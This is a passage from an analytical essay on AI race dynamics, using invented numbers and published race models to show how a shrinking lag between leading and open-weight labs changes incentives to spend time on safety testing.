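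An example with invented numbers shows what such a model would add. Suppose a leader earns 10 a month from a new AI model until an imitator matches it, and nothing afterwards. The leader earns 90 if the lag is nine months and 30 if it is three. If the AI model cost 25 to develop, the leader has 65 left after the longer lag and 5 after the shorter one. Safety research that does not help sell the product has to be funded from that remainder or by investors.

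The cost of delaying a release depends on how the imitator builds its model. An imitator that trains on the leader's outputs can begin only after the release. If the leader spends an extra month on testing, the imitator also arrives a month later, and the leader earns the same money a month later. An imitator that does its own training arrives on the same date regardless of when the leader releases, so the extra month costs the leader a month's earnings, or 10. That is 11 percent of the model's earnings when the lag is nine months and 33 percent when it is three.

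Suppose that the leader has other business worth 200, that a disaster would destroy everything it has, and that the risk of disaster is 5 percent without the extra month of testing. If the imitator does its own training, the month is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk by at least 3.4 percentage points when the lag is nine months, or 4.3 points when it is three. The threshold is higher with the shorter lag because the leader would lose less in a disaster. If the imitator has to wait for the release, almost any reduction in risk makes the month worthwhile.

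The example has only one leader, so it cannot show the opposite effect, in which several labs hurry less because a three-month advantage is hardly worth racing for. A full model would need both effects. It would have to include profits that depend on the size of the lead, the money and time that safety takes, the date when the imitator can start, and some chance that the imitator becomes a contender. None of the race models described so far includes all of these.

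Among open-weight developers, Moonshot has the best claim to being a contender, because it builds on its own large model and has briefly outscored a leading closed lab. Its main weakness is a shortage of computing power. Most of the others look more like imitators for now, although Amazon and Meta could afford to become contenders.

### If the lag fell from nine months to three

The next table applies the models to an open-weight developer whose lag shrinks from nine months to three. The rows for the 2013 model assume, as before, that e = 1 and that dropping all precautions saves 12 months.

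| Model | Nine months behind | Three months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 model, known capabilities, no other close rival | 25% risk of disaster | 75% risk of disaster |
| 2013 model, known capabilities, closed runner-up two months behind | 83% risk | 83% risk |
| 2013 model, nobody knows any capability | Depends on the number of developers | No change |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Depends on the number of firms and their resources | No change |
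| Gan, open-weight lab's chance of the prize against three level closed labs | 15% | 21% |
| Imitator example, cut in risk needed to justify a month of testing | 3.4 points | 4.3 points |

The labs start level in all of Gan's published cases, but the rule that divides the prize can include one that finishes late. With Gan's baseline decisiveness, an open-weight lab three months behind is almost a full contender. Even so, the closed labs hurry about as much as they would if it were further behind. In both cases, each loses about 2.7 percent of its stake by delaying a month. An additional lab speeds up the others in Gan's model mainly because each then bears a smaller share of the hazard, and that share does not depend on the lag.

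In the model by Stafford and colleagues, competitors are one or two levels apart, and nobody has worked out how many months a level represents. If a follower could win by rushing from three months behind but not from nine, narrowing the lag from nine months to three would lead a hostile follower to gamble and make the race much more dangerous. If a follower could already win from nine months behind, the same narrowing could remove the reason to gamble. The effect also depends on enmity, and a company that wants customers may have less of it than a government that fears losing a war.

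Fudenberg and Koh's model has the same difficulty with units. In the earlier example, a leader waits only if its lead is below about 0.29. If nine months corresponds to a lead of 0.6, then three months corresponds to 0.2, and a leader that would have raced forever at nine months can wait at three. If nine months corresponds to 0.2, the leader could have waited at nine months too. Waiting also works only if the follower then slows down. A developer that has published its weights can slow its own work, but it cannot stop others from continuing to develop the released model.

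The lag plays no part in Polborn's model, but it matters for the kind of danger that GLM-5.3 illustrates. Anthropic gave an earlier model with strong hacking skills, Claude Mythos Preview, only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. According to Fasano and colleagues, models with similar abilities became widely available about five months later. For this danger, the lag is the time defenders have to repair their systems before a careless public release. Cutting it from nine months to three leaves them a third of the time, even if every developer is as careful as before.
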